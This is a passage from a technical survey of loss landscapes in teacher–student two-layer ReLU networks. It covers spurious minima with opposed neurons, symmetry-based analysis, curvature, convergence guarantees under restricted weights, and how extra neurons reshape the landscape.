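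In *On the Principle of Least Symmetry Breaking in Shallow ReLU Models*, Arjevani and Field (2019) deduce that gradient flow keeps any symmetry it starts with. They also deduce that a matrix that is critical among the matrices sharing its symmetry is critical among all matrices, so one can find critical points with a given symmetry by searching only the matrices that have it. A minimum within this smaller set can still be a saddle of the full loss, as when two identical student neurons lie on the bisector of two teacher neurons.

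Suppose the $k$ neurons are split into a group of $k-m$ and a group of $m$, and a matrix does not change when the same permutation reorders its rows and columns within each group. The matrix has six unknowns, because each group has one value on the diagonal and one off it, and each of the two blocks that link the groups has a single value. If $m=1$, the smaller group has no off-diagonal entries, so there are five unknowns. If $m=0$, there are two, the $x$ and $y$ of Tian's symmetric starting points.

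### Five numbers at width 6

The three runs by Safran and Shamir that got stuck at width 6 all ended with the same weights, up to reordering:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}
-0.6015&0.2245&0.2245&0.2245&0.2245&0.2245\\
0.3080&0.9867&-0.0504&-0.0504&-0.0504&-0.0504\\
0.3080&-0.0504&0.9867&-0.0504&-0.0504&-0.0504\\
0.3080&-0.0504&-0.0504&0.9867&-0.0504&-0.0504\\
0.3080&-0.0504&-0.0504&-0.0504&0.9867&-0.0504\\
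0.3080&-0.0504&-0.0504&-0.0504&-0.0504&0.9867
\end{pmatrix}$$

This is the case $m=1$, in which the 36 weights take only five distinct values. Student neurons 2 to 6 each lie about 18 degrees from their own teacher neuron. Student neuron 1 makes an angle of 140 degrees with the remaining teacher neuron, so it points mostly away from it. Any of the six teacher neurons can be the mismatched one, and the student's neurons can be ordered in 720 ways, so this minimum has 4,320 copies.

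The other five neurons compensate for the opposed one. Each has a weight of 0.3080 on $x_1$. The six neurons' weights add up to 0.94 on $x_1$ and 1.01 on each of the other coordinates. The teacher's weights add up to exactly 1 on every coordinate.

The Gaussian gradient formula shows why neuron 1 does not turn round. Three terms act on its weight of −0.6015:

- Its own teacher neuron raises the weight at a rate equal to the fraction of inputs on which both are active. At 140 degrees that fraction is only 0.111.
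- Each of the other student neurons is active together with neuron 1 on 24.8% of inputs and has weight 0.3080 on $x_1$. Together they lower the weight at a rate of $5\times0.248\times0.308\approx0.382$.
- A term proportional to neuron 1's own weights shrinks them all towards zero, which raises this one at a rate of 0.272.

The rates cancel up to rounding. The compensation that keeps the loss low also pushes the opposed neuron away from where it should go.

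### Why an opposed neuron costs so little

For large $k$ the loss at this kind of minimum tends to zero, even though one neuron ends up pointing exactly the wrong way. The reason is an identity:

$$\max(0,-z)=\max(0,z)-z.$$

An opposed ReLU neuron differs from the correct one only by a linear function, so the rest of the network only has to add $z$ back. Suppose each of the other neurons has an extra weight of $2/k$ on the opposed coordinate. About half of them are active on any input, so together they add about $z$. The number of active neurons varies by about $\sqrt k/2$ from input to input, which leaves an error of about $z/\sqrt k$ and a loss of about $0.5/k$. Small adjustments to the remaining weights lower this to

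$$\Big(\frac12-\frac2{\pi^2}\Big)\frac1k\approx\frac{0.297}{k}.$$

At width 6, $2/k$ is 0.333, close to the actual 0.3080.

### Families at every width

The five equations for such a critical point involve $k$ only as a coefficient. For example, the squared length of an ordinary neuron is $a_1^2+(k-2)a_2^2+a_3^2$, where $a_1$ is its weight on its own coordinate, $a_3$ on the opposed one and $a_2$ on each of the others. One can therefore treat $k$ as a real number and follow a solution as $k$ changes. Arjevani and Field (2020), in *Symmetry & Critical Points for a Model Shallow Neural Network*, also change the activation gradually from linear to ReLU by lowering its slope on negative inputs from 1 to 0. In the linear network, a point is critical exactly when the neurons' weights on each coordinate add up to 1, which leaves three of the five numbers free. They solve for the right starting point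 among these and follow a curve of critical points from there to the ReLU network. The starting point is already close to the final one, which fits the sums of 0.94 and 1.01 at width 6.

For large $k$ they expand the solution in powers of $1/\sqrt k$. The square root appears because the opposed neuron has $k-1$ small weights of size about $4/(\pi k)$, which together tilt it by an angle of order $1/\sqrt k$. In that paper they followed the curves numerically at particular widths and only conjectured that the critical points are minima for every large $k$.

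In a sequel, *Analytic Study of Families of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Arjevani and Field (2021) prove that several infinite families of spurious minima exist for every $k\ge9$, with as many input dimensions as neurons. This extends the existence result beyond the 20 neurons covered by the computer-assisted proof. The minima remain even when the student's output weights are also trained.

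| Form of the student for large $k$ | Loss for large $k$ | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| every neuron matches its teacher neuron | 0 | $k!$ |
| one opposed neuron | $0.297/k$ | $k\cdot k!$ |
| two opposed neurons | $0.595/k$ | $\binom k2\,k!$ |
| three opposed neurons | $0.892/k$ | $\binom k3\,k!$ |
| almost every neuron opposed (three families) | tends to $\tfrac12-\tfrac1\pi\approx0.182$ | $k!$, $k\cdot k!$ or $\binom k2\,k!$ |

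Each opposed neuron adds the same amount to the leading term of the loss, but the formulas become accurate slowly as the width grows. At width 10, Arjevani and Field found minima with one and two opposed neurons at losses of 0.018 and 0.035, where the leading terms give 0.030 and 0.059. The second loss is already nearly twice the first, as it is in the leading terms.

The last row has a simple geometric description when no neuron is an exception. To leading order, student neuron $i$ is

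$$w_i=-v_i+\frac2k\,(v_1+\dots+v_k),$$

which is the teacher neuron after a half-turn about the average teacher direction. These vectors are still orthonormal and have the same sum as the teacher's, so the linear part of the function is right and only the rest is wrong.

As $k$ decreases, the critical points of the one-opposed family change from minima to saddles at $k\approx5.71$. This agrees with the experiments of Safran and Shamir, but it covers only one family, so it does not settle whether bad minima exist at widths 3 to 5.

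### Curvature at good and bad minima

Because of the symmetry, the Hessian also has only a small number of distinct eigenvalues, out of $k^2$ in total when the output weights are fixed, and that number does not grow with $k$. Arjevani and Field computed them up to errors of order $1/\sqrt k$. For $k=20$, the leading formulas give 190 eigenvalues near 0.091, 19 near 0.25, 170 near 0.409, and 21 between about 2.8 and 5.9. Only the values in the last group grow in proportion to $k$. The largest eigenvalue limits the step size while the smallest sets the slowest rate of progress, so gradient descent near a minimum needs more steps as the network gets wider.

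To this accuracy, the eigenvalues are the same at the global minimum and at every spurious family in the table. Arjevani and Field conclude that, in this model, no measure of flatness based only on the Hessian's eigenvalues can distinguish good minima from bad ones. This holds in the limit of large $k$, but the eigenvalues differ clearly at the widths anyone has simulated. The smallest eigenvalue is 0.091 at the global minimum, while at the spurious minima that Safran and Shamir found it averaged 0.0047 at width 6 and 0.038 at width 20.

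Gradient descent from standard random starts routinely finds the families with a few opposed neurons but never those with almost every neuron opposed, although both consist of genuine minima. Arjevani (2023), in *Hidden Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, calls the second kind hidden and computes the next term in the expansion of each eigenvalue. The smallest eigenvalue is about $0.091-0.318/\sqrt k$ at a hidden minimum and about $0.091-0.101/\sqrt k$ at a minimum with one opposed neuron. The hidden minima are therefore flatter, so a preference for flat minima would not explain why training misses them. Arjevani also shows that the path along which the loss rises most slowly has less symmetry when it starts from a hidden minimum. This distinguishes the two kinds mathematically, but it is not known why training avoids the hidden ones.

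### Least symmetry breaking

All the spurious minima above keep much of the teacher's symmetry. The teacher's weight matrix is unchanged by any permutation of the $k$ neurons applied to rows and columns together. A minimum with one opposed neuron is still unchanged by any permutation of the other $k-1$, and no symmetry group lies strictly between these two. Arjevani and Field's principle of least symmetry breaking is that the spurious minima training finds tend to have the largest symmetry groups possible short of the teacher's own.

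The evidence for the principle is experimental. Arjevani and Field ran stochastic gradient descent 100 times with 20 neurons, and every end point had the block pattern of a split into two groups. Doubling the length of half of the teacher's weight vectors reduced the teacher's symmetry, and the end points adapted to the smaller symmetry group. The pattern also appeared with inputs drawn uniformly from $[-1,1]$, with a leaky ReLU, and with the softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU.

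Two of their tests gave evidence against it. In deeper networks the pattern appeared only in the layers nearest the input. The pattern also gradually disappeared as they shifted the uniform inputs from $[-1,1]$ to $[0,2]$, although the loss kept exactly the same symmetry. On $[0,2]$ every input coordinate is non-negative, so the teacher is simply $x_1+\dots+x_k$. Any student with non-negative weights that sum to 1 on each coordinate then fits perfectly, and most such students have no symmetry.

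A symmetric loss can have asymmetric minima unless it is strictly convex, in which case the minimum is unique and every permutation must leave it unchanged. For the non-convex loss, Arjevani and Field prove that minima with these symmetries exist and derive their values and curvature. They do not prove that these are the only spurious minima, or why training should end at them.

### Counting opposed neurons

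Huang and colleagues reach the same families from the equations of training. By the Gaussian formula, the gradient for each student neuron is a combination of the student's and teacher's weight vectors, with coefficients that depend only on lengths and angles. Taking its inner product with any of these vectors shows that the overlaps

$$Q_{ij}=w_i\cdot w_j,\qquad R_{im}=w_i\cdot v_m$$

change at rates that depend only on the overlaps themselves. They form a closed system, whatever the input dimension. A student with 17 neurons on 784 inputs has 13,328 weights, but 442 overlaps describe its whole course of training against a 17-neuron teacher. The same equations describe stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once, if its step size is small enough.

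Huang and colleagues solved these equations numerically from 10,000 random starts with 17 neurons in both networks. The final losses fell into narrow, separate bands, one for each number of opposed neurons.

| Opposed neurons | Share of runs | Share if each neuron were opposed independently with probability 11.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.1% | 13.0% |
| 1 | 27.5% | 28.2% |
| 2 | 29.1% | 28.7% |
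| 3 | 18.9% | 18.3% |
| 4 | 7.6% | 8.2% |

The last column is a simple binomial fit with no derivation behind it, but it comes surprisingly close, which suggests that the neurons go wrong almost independently. The typical number of opposed neurons would then grow with the width. That would explain why the average loss of Safran and Shamir's trapped runs rose from 0.021 at width 8 to 0.033 at width 20, even though the loss of each family falls with $k$.

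Changing the optimiser made little difference at this width. Runs reached the global minimum 13.2% of the time with trainable output weights and 14.1% of the time with fixed-length student weight vectors. Adding student neurons helps much more.

To compute the loss of each band, Huang and colleagues assume that the overlaps have the two-group block pattern, with $k_1$ opposed neurons and $k-k_1$ others. They took this pattern from their simulations, where the squared lengths of the neurons at the end of training fell into two clusters of about the right relative sizes. The pattern leaves six distinct values in $R$ and five in $Q$, and they solve the resulting 11 equations with Newton's method. The predicted losses match the centres of the bands, which is good evidence that the assumption describes where training ends. But solving these equations finds only critical points with the pattern,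 so it cannot rule out minima without it. Arjevani and Field identified the same pattern, and neither group has derived it from the loss alone.

### Other activations and other teachers

These families should exist for the ReLU, the leaky ReLU and the softplus, because $\sigma(z)-\sigma(-z)$ is a multiple of $z$ and the other neurons can therefore offset an opposed neuron with a linear correction. The error function is odd, so the difference is $2\sigma(z)$, which is not linear. Huang and colleagues found opposed neurons with a leaky ReLU at width 12 and none with the error function, although they ran only a few starts with the error function.

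The dependence on an orthonormal teacher is harder to assess. The exact reduction needs a teacher with symmetry, but the teacher need not be orthogonal. If all its weight vectors have the same length and every pair meets at the same angle, each reordering of them corresponds to a rotation or reflection that leaves the distribution of Gaussian inputs unchanged. The five-number form then still works, with coefficients along the teacher's directions in place of the coordinates, but the equations change, and the width at which saddles become minima may change too.

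A random teacher has no such symmetry, so the argument about the gradient does not apply. The minima still exist if the teacher is close to orthonormal. Huang and colleagues tested this with random teachers in 196, 392 and 784 dimensions, where the cosine of the angle between two teacher neurons is typically about 0.07, 0.05 and 0.04. The bands of final loss widened as the dimension fell but stayed centred on the predicted values, and the blocks in $R$ were still visible despite the noise.

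Huang and colleagues expect the same behaviour for any teacher with linearly independent weight vectors. Their experiments do not test the general case, since all their random teachers had nearly orthogonal weight vectors. The weight vectors in the narrow-cone teachers of Sandbrink and colleagues are far from orthogonal.

Zimmermann and colleagues show that, for teachers whose weight vectors all lie in one plane, adding their linear term makes every local minimum of the population loss with non-negative output weights fit the teacher exactly, however close together the teacher's directions are. Such teachers cannot be orthonormal if they have more than two neurons. The linear term can supply the missing $z$, so an opposed neuron no longer needs compensation from the others and works as well as an aligned one.

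## Guarantees on restricted sets of weights

With 12 or more ReLU neurons in both teacher and student, training from most random starting points ends at a spurious minimum. Some theorems still guarantee success by restricting either the student's weights or where training starts. Such a restriction may already contain part of the answer, such as which student neuron corresponds to which teacher neuron.

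### One filter shared by all neurons

Convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, apply the same small set of weights, called a filter, to different parts of the input. Brutzkus and Globerson (2017), in *Globally Optimal Gradient Descent for a ConvNet with Gaussian Inputs*, study a simple version. The input splits into $k$ blocks that do not overlap, each neuron applies the filter $w$ to its own block $x[i]$, and the network averages the results:

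$$f(x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\max(0,\,w\cdot x[i]).$$

The teacher has the same form with a filter $v$, which we take to have length 1. The neurons' full weight vectors are copies of $w$ in separate blocks, so they are always perpendicular and equally long. With $r=\|w\|$, the angle $\theta$ between $w$ and $v$, and $g(\theta)=\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta$ as for a single neuron, the loss without the factor ½ is

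$$\frac1{k^2}\Big[\gamma r^2-r\Big(\frac{k\,g(\theta)}\pi+2\beta\Big)+\gamma\Big],\qquad \beta=\frac{k(k-1)}{2\pi},\quad\gamma=\beta+\frac k2.$$

For any fixed length of $w$, the loss falls as the angle between $w$ and the teacher filter $v$ shrinks. The only critical points away from the origin are therefore $v$ itself and one point in the opposite direction, $w=-\frac{k-1}{k-1+\pi}v$, which is about $-0.74v$ for ten neurons. The origin is a local maximum for $k>1$.

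The opposite point is a non-strict saddle, because turning the filter by a small angle lowers the loss only in proportion to the cube of the angle. The theorem about avoiding strict saddles does not apply, so Brutzkus and Globerson track the angle between $w$ and $v$ directly. For a small enough step size, each step replaces $w$ by a positive multiple of $w$ plus a non-negative multiple of $v$. The new filter's direction lies between those of $w$ and $v$, so a filter that does not start exactly opposite to $v$ never becomes opposite to it. They prove that gradient descent from a random start on the unit sphere reaches a loss of order $\varepsilon$ in order $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps, with probability as close to 1 as desired.

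The shared filter fixes in advance which student neuron corresponds to which teacher neuron, and two student neurons cannot move towards the same teacher neuron. Training has to learn only one vector, much as in the single-neuron problem.

The Gaussian inputs are essential. For general inputs and any $k\ge2$, Brutzkus and Globerson prove that finding a filter with nearly zero loss is NP-complete, even if some filter fits perfectly. They reduce from the problem of colouring the elements of a set with $k$ colours so that no subset on a given list has only one colour. They divide the filter into $k$ segments, one per colour, and choose inputs on which each neuron uses only its own segment, so sharing a filter is no restriction. One example per element forces some segment to have a positive weight for that element, and the element takes that segment's colour. One example per listed subset has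 label 0, so no segment can have positive weights for every element of the subset.

They tried this with 40 elements and 760 subsets, which give 800 training examples. AdaGrad, an optimiser similar to Adam, got stuck at a loss of about 0.06, compared with a loss of order 0.1 for all-zero weights. On 800 Gaussian inputs labelled by the same teacher filter, AdaGrad recovered the filter.

Bad minima reappear when the blocks overlap. Suppose a filter of two weights moves along the input one coordinate at a time, and the teacher filter $v$ is a positive multiple of $(-1,1)$. If the student filter starts with a positive first weight and a negative second weight, as it does for a quarter of random starting directions, gradient descent with a step size below ⅓ preserves those signs. With four neurons, the lowest loss in this region is 28% of the loss of a network that always outputs zero, and the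 student filter there is about $-0.85v$. Each student neuron points opposite to its own teacher neuron but is only 60 degrees from the neighbouring teacher neurons, and this overlap with the neighbours keeps the student filter there.

For longer filters there is only experimental evidence. Brutzkus and Globerson tested more than 1,200 teacher filters with various amounts of overlap, and for each filter at least one start in 17 succeeded. At that rate, at least one of 50 restarts would succeed about 95% of the time.

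### Weights near the identity

Li and Yuan consider a student with as many neurons as input coordinates. They write neuron $i$'s weight vector as $e_i+w_i$, where $e_i$ is the $i$-th coordinate direction, and the teacher's corresponding vector as $e_i+w_i^*$. Let $W$ and $W^*$ be the matrices with columns $w_i$ and $w_i^*$. Their theorem requires at least 100 neurons and small spectral norms for $W^*$ and the initial $W$, where the spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. Under these conditions, stochastic gradient descent with small enough steps and noise approaches the teacher in two phases.

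The first phase is necessary because the gradient can initially point away from the teacher. The reason lies in the total difference in length,

$$\Phi=\sum_i\big(\|e_i+w_i^*\|-\|e_i+w_i\|\big).$$

The neurons are all nearly perpendicular, so the Gaussian gradient formula gives every student neuron a push of about $\Phi/(2\pi)$ along its own direction. If the student neurons are too short in total, all of them lengthen, even those that are already too long. With many neurons, this shared push can outweigh the correction each neuron needs.

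Li and Yuan use $\Phi$ as a potential function, a quantity that shrinks during training even when the distance to the teacher does not. The common push changes all the lengths together, so $\Phi$ shrinks at a rate proportional to the number of neurons. The proof also has to track the sum of the errors $w_i^*-w_i$, which affects $\Phi$ and shrinks at a similar rate. With step size $\eta$, the first phase takes at most $1/(16\eta)$ steps, and the spectral norm of $W$ stays below 1/100.

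In the second phase the loss is one-point strongly convex towards the teacher. Li and Yuan expand the angles around 90 degrees and bound the inner product of the negative gradient with $W^*-W$ from below by roughly

$$\Big(\frac\pi2-c\,|\Phi|-1.3-0.085\Big)\|W^*-W\|^2,$$

where $c$ is a constant, 1.3 bounds the first-order terms and 0.085 bounds the rest. Since $\pi/2\approx1.571$, the bracket is positive when $\Phi$ is small. For $\Phi\le0.1$ they prove that it is at least 0.03.

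A simulation with 1,500 neurons and $W^*=0$ showed both phases. For about 15 steps the gradient pointed away from the teacher while $\Phi$ fell. The direction then became favourable, but the distance to the teacher hardly changed in the first 100 steps.

The restriction assumes most of the solution. A spectral norm of at most 1/100 puts every weight vector, in both networks, within 0.6 degrees of its own coordinate axis. Each student neuron therefore starts next to the correct teacher neuron, and training only has to remove many small errors that add up in the output. The spurious minimum at width 6, where one neuron has weight −0.60 on its own coordinate, is far outside this region. In experiments with 100 input dimensions and spectral norms of about 0.6, also far outside the region, all five runs reached the teacher, but the same network without the identity term did not.

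### A neighbourhood of the teacher

A teacher need not be near the identity for a result of this type. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2017), in *Recovery Guarantees for One-hidden-layer Neural Networks*, assume only that its $k$ weight vectors are linearly independent, and prove that the empirical loss is strongly convex near them. Suppose that the output weights $b_j$ are known and that each hidden weight vector moves from $v_j$ to $v_j+u_j$. To second order, the population loss rises by

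$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_j b_j\,\sigma'(v_j\cdot x)\,(u_j\cdot x)\Big)^2\Big].$$

This can be zero for some activations. With $\sigma(z)=z^2$ and two neurons with output weight 1, choosing $u_1=v_2$ and $u_2=-v_1$ makes the sum zero for every input. For ReLU neurons, $\sigma'$ jumps from 0 to 1 where $v_j\cdot x=0$, and the sum can stay zero across this boundary only if $u_j$ is a multiple of $v_j$. If this holds for every $j$, the sum is a weighted sum of the teacher neurons. Because these neurons are linearly independent, it is zero for every input only if every $u_j$ is zero.

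The lower bound on the curvature depends on how close the teacher's weight vectors are to being linearly dependent, and in the worst case it shrinks exponentially with $k$. The required number of examples is proportional to the input dimension, up to logarithms and factors that depend on the teacher. For smooth activations, Zhong and colleagues deduce that gradient descent converges linearly from any start in the neighbourhood. Their proof uses fresh examples at every step because the curvature bound assumes weights that do not depend on the sample. In their experiments, reusing the same examples also worked.

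Getting into the neighbourhood takes a different algorithm. For Gaussian inputs, the average of $y\,(xx^\top-I)$ is a matrix of the form $\sum_j c_j\bar v_j\bar v_j^\top$, where $\bar v_j$ is the direction of $v_j$. This matrix generally determines the subspace spanned by the $\bar v_j$, but not the individual directions. For instance, $aa^\top+bb^\top$ is the same matrix for every pair of perpendicular unit vectors $a,b$ in a given plane. Similar averages with cubic or quartic polynomials of $x$ give tensors, which are arrays with three or four indices. Each tensor is a weighted sum of tensor powers of the $\bar v_j$, and it determines the terms of that sum uniquely if the $\bar v_j$ are linearly independent. The cubic average is zero for the ReLU, so the method uses the quartic one.

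Zhong and colleagues first estimate the subspace and then decompose a small $k\times k\times k$ tensor inside it. This needs a number of examples proportional to $d$, whereas decomposing the full tensor would need about $d^3$. The combined theorem shows that the two steps recover the teacher from Gaussian data, without prior information about its directions, for smooth homogeneous activations such as $\max(0,z)^2$ but not for the ReLU.

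The tensor step is the global part of the method, and it finds every neuron approximately and the sign of every output weight exactly. Gradient descent then improves the accuracy, and the number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. In a test with five neurons, ten input dimensions and the activation $\max(0,z)^2$, tensor initialisation was the fastest. A random start also converged if the output weights were fixed at their correct values, but not if they had to be learned. The linear independence assumption excludes the hard teachers whose weight vectors all lie in one plane.

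### Small loss with extra neurons

If the student has more neurons than the teacher, the loss is no longer strongly convex around its global minima. Zhou, Ge and Jin (2021), in *A Local Convergence Theory for Mildly Over-Parameterized Two-Layer Neural Network*, illustrate this with one teacher neuron and two student neurons, one on each side of it at a small angle $\delta$. If the students' weighted sum equals the teacher's vector, the network is wrong only on inputs between the neurons' kinks. The error on these inputs and the fraction of inputs affected are both of order $\delta$, so the loss is of order $\delta^3$. A single student neuron of the right length at angle $\delta$ has a loss of order $\delta^2$.

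Their restriction is on the loss, with no condition on distance. The activation is $|z|$, and each student neuron computes $\|w_i\|\,|w_i\cdot x|$, so its output weight is never negative. If the loss is below a threshold $\varepsilon_0$, then

$$\|\nabla L\|\ge\kappa L$$

for a constant $\kappa>0$. This is weaker than the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, which has $\sqrt L$ on the right. Along gradient flow it gives $dL/d\tau\le-\kappa^2L^2$, so the loss falls at least as fast as $1/(\kappa^2\tau)$. Gradient descent has the same type of rate, and every student neuron that keeps a non-zero weight ends up aligned with a teacher neuron. Both $\varepsilon_0$ and $\kappa$ depend on the teacher's width, its neurons' lengths and, for $\varepsilon_0$, the smallest angle between them. Neither depends on the student's width.

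The proof has three steps.

1. Every teacher neuron must have a student neuron nearby. Near the teacher neuron's kink, student neurons that point elsewhere are almost linear and cannot reproduce the kink, so without a close neighbour the loss would be large.
2. The weighted sum of the student neurons around each teacher neuron must be close to that teacher neuron. The proof separates the error from wrong sums from the error due to misplaced kinks and shows that both are small.
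3. Moving each nearby student neuron towards its share of the teacher neuron, and shrinking the remaining ones, therefore lowers the loss at a rate of at least $L$.

The output weights must be non-negative, since two identical neurons with opposite output weights would cancel whatever their direction. With ReLU neurons, the conclusion about directions can fail even at zero loss. Three ReLU neurons whose weight vectors sum to zero compute the same function as three neurons with the opposite weight vectors, because $\max(0,z)-\max(0,-z)=z$. Fitting the best linear function first turns the ReLU problem into the one with $|z|$. For teachers in a plane, Zimmermann and colleagues showed that a learned linear term makes the small-loss condition unnecessary.

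To find a starting point with small loss, Zhou and colleagues need a number of student neurons exponential in the input dimension $d$ if they choose the neurons' directions at random and fit only their lengths. Estimating the teacher's subspace first reduces this number to exponential in the teacher's width, which is polynomial in $d$ only if the teacher has at most about $\log d/\log\log d$ neurons.

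### Unit-length weights and a different loss

Fixing the lengths of the weight vectors reveals much less about the teacher. Huang and colleagues trained students from 10,000 random starts at each width, keeping every weight vector in both networks at the same length, and found that this restriction also helped much less.

| Neurons in teacher and student | Reached the teacher, free lengths | Reached the teacher, fixed lengths |
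|---|---|---|
| 6 | 98.8% | 100% |
| 8 | 86.1% | 95.1% |
| 10 | 66.4% | 75.9% |
| 12 | 45.1% | 50.1% |
| 17 | 13.2% | 14.1% |
| 20 | 5.2% | 5.6% |

The remaining runs ended at the same kind of minima, with some neurons opposed. The constraint also makes a perfect fit impossible if the student is wider than the teacher and its output weights are fixed at 1. A unit-length ReLU neuron has an average output of about 0.4, so a student with 19 neurons has an average output 0.8 higher than a teacher with 17. This excess alone adds 0.32 to the loss, and the best runs reached a loss of 0.355.

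Hermite polynomials show which part of the loss creates the opposed neurons. Ge, Lee and Ma (2017), in *Learning One-hidden-layer Neural Networks with Landscape Design*, prove that for unit weight vectors the population loss, without the factor ½, is

$$\sum_{j\ge0}u_j^2\,\Big\|\sum_i b_i\,v_i^{\otimes j}-\sum_i a_i\,w_i^{\otimes j}\Big\|^2,$$

where $u_j$ is the activation's $j$-th Hermite coefficient and $v^{\otimes j}$ is the array of all products of $j$ coordinates of $v$. Every term asks for a decomposition of a different tensor into the same neurons. For the ReLU, the only odd term is $j=1$. Reversing a neuron leaves the even terms unchanged, so the degree-one term alone makes the other neurons compensate.

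Ge and colleagues therefore keep only degrees two and four by training a student with the activation $u_2h_2+u_4h_4$ on the teacher's ReLU labels. The squared error then contains only these two terms and a constant, and a student neuron pointing opposite to a teacher neuron fits as well as an aligned one. The degree-two term gives a strong early signal, but the degree-four term is needed to separate the neurons of an orthonormal teacher with equal output weights, because degree two fails there for the same reason as the matrix in the tensor method. In experiments, stochastic gradient descent on this loss recovered the teacher, where the ordinary loss failed. The claim that this loss has no spurious minima is only a conjecture.

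The theorem by Ge and colleagues concerns a third objective, which uses degree four alone. Up to constants, for an orthonormal teacher it is

$$\sum_i b_i\sum_{j\ne l}(v_i\cdot w_j)^2(v_i\cdot w_l)^2-\mu\sum_{i,j}b_i\,(v_i\cdot w_j)^4+\lambda\sum_j\big(\|w_j\|^2-1\big)^2.$$

The first part penalises pairs of student neurons that overlap with the same teacher neuron. For two teacher neurons with output weight 1, it is 0 if the student matches the teacher and 1 if both student neurons lie on the bisector, where they tend to collapse when trained on the ordinary loss. The second part, weighted by a small $\mu$, rewards alignment, and the third keeps the lengths near 1. One can estimate the whole objective from examples by averaging the labels times quartic polynomials of $x$.

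For an orthonormal teacher with positive output weights, every local minimum of this objective is global and equals the teacher's neurons up to order, sign and a slight change of length. All saddles are strict, and stochastic gradient descent gets close to a minimum in polynomial time. A simple regression then gives the output weights and the signs. The unit lengths contain no information about the teacher here, but the method requires knowing that the inputs are Gaussian. It also relies on a weak signal, since $u_4^2$ for the ReLU is only about 0.0066, a twelfth of $u_2^2$.

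### Orthonormal students

Requiring the student's weight vectors to be orthonormal is a much stronger restriction. Huang and colleagues argue that it excludes the minima with a few opposed neurons, because the other neurons can no longer adjust their lengths and overlaps to compensate for the opposed ones.

The constrained landscape can still have spurious local minima. Giving the teacher's neurons a half-turn about their average direction produces an orthonormal student. The minima with almost every neuron opposed have approximately this form. By symmetry, this student is a critical point of the constrained loss. For orthonormal students, the loss is a constant minus the sum of the average products of all student–teacher pairs. With 17 neurons, its second derivative at this point is positive along every rotation of the student, so the point is a spurious local minimum, with a loss of about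 0.097.

Training under the orthonormal constraint succeeded with two neurons. With 17, it had not converged after 12 million steps, and after 20 million the losses were between 0.18 and 0.30, mostly near 0.22. Huang and colleagues attribute this failure to the constraint, which prevents student neurons from becoming correlated as they approach the teacher neurons.

The Hermite expansion suggests another reason for the slow progress. An orthonormal student that spans the teacher's subspace matches the degree-two term whichever way its neurons point. If it also matches the teacher's average direction, the remaining terms contribute a loss of at most about 0.19 for 17 neurons, close to where the runs stalled. From there, only the weak terms of degree four and above can align each student neuron with its own teacher neuron.

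### Orthonormal teachers without low-degree terms

Those higher terms are enough to sort the neurons if nothing else interferes. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) restricts the teacher and the activation but not the student's weights. The teacher's weight vectors are orthonormal, its output weights are positive, and the activation is even with an information exponent of at least 4, as with $z^4-6z^2+3$. Each student neuron's output weight equals the squared length of its weight vector, so both layers train together.

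With exponent 4, a student neuron's small overlap $m$ with a teacher neuron of output weight $b$ grows at a rate proportional to $b\,m^3$, so it becomes large in a time proportional to $1/(b\,m^2)$. If a student neuron starts with overlaps of 0.02 and 0.01 with two equally strong teacher neurons, the first overlap becomes large in a quarter of the time the second would need, and the student neuron aligns with the first teacher neuron. The student neuron then grows to the right length, which removes that teacher neuron's contribution from the error, so other student neurons no longer move towards that teacher neuron.

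Ren and colleagues prove that very small random initial weights and about $P\log P$ student neurons are enough to recover all $P$ teacher neurons, if $P$ is at most a small power of $d$. With information exponent $j$, online stochastic gradient descent needs about $d^{\,j-1}$ examples, times a factor polynomial in $P$ and in the inverse of the smallest output weight. The exponent of $d$ is the same as for a single neuron. Each teacher neuron is learned abruptly, at a time that depends on its output weight and its largest initial overlap with a student neuron. If the output weights decrease as a power of their rank, the sum of these abrupt drops is a smooth power-law decline in the total loss.

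The ReLU does not satisfy the assumption on the activation. Li and colleagues observe that most existing theory avoids the collapse and splitting of ReLU neurons by assuming nearly orthogonal teachers, initialization close to the solution or a high information exponent, or by modifying the algorithm.

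## What extra neurons remove and what they leave

Restricting the weights or the starting point makes success provable, but choosing the restriction often requires knowing part of the answer. Giving the student more neurons than the teacher requires knowing only roughly how wide the teacher is. In practice, the extra neurons help a great deal. When Safran and Shamir trained students on an orthonormal teacher with 19 neurons, 93.4% of runs ended at a spurious minimum with 19 student neurons and 49.1% with 20. Splitting one neuron in two at a spurious minimum shows why extra neurons help and why they sometimes fail.

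### Splitting a neuron

If a student $f$ is at a critical point of the loss, one neuron $a\,\sigma(w\cdot x)$ can be replaced by two neurons with the same hidden weights $w$ and output weights $\beta a$ and $(1-\beta)a$. The wider network computes the same function. The gradient of its loss is also zero, because each derivative with respect to the new neurons' weights is a multiple of a derivative that was already zero. One critical point of the narrow network therefore becomes a line of critical points in the wider one as $\beta$ varies.

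Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, show that a strict saddle always becomes a line of strict saddles. A minimum can stay a minimum or turn into a saddle, and Fukumizu and Amari (2000), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, worked out which. Move the hidden weights of the two copies by $(1-\beta)h$ and $-\beta h$. To first order, the network's output does not change. To second order, the loss changes by

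$$\tfrac12\beta(1-\beta)\,h^\top M h,\qquad M=a\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-y)\,\sigma''(w\cdot x)\,xx^\top\big].$$

To second order, this change does not interact with any other small change of the weights. If the original minimum curves upwards in every direction, $M$ therefore determines whether the split points are minima or saddles. If all eigenvalues of $M$ are positive, the split points are minima for $\beta$ between 0 and 1 and saddles for $\beta$ outside that range. If all are negative, it is the other way round. If $M$ has eigenvalues of both signs, every split with two non-zero output weights gives a saddle.

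Şimşek and colleagues also count the sets of critical points that splitting creates, assuming smooth activations and a target that ten neurons fit in only one way, up to reordering. At width 10, each distinct minimum of the nine-neuron network produces 4.5 times as many sets as there are global minima. By their formulas, the ratio drops to 1.75 at width 11 and to less than 0.01 at width 50. The counts do not measure how many starting points lead to each set, so they are only suggestive evidence about training. A single extra neuron joins all the separate global minima into one connected set, since it can take over another neuron's role while that neuron moves elsewhere.

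### The test for ReLU neurons

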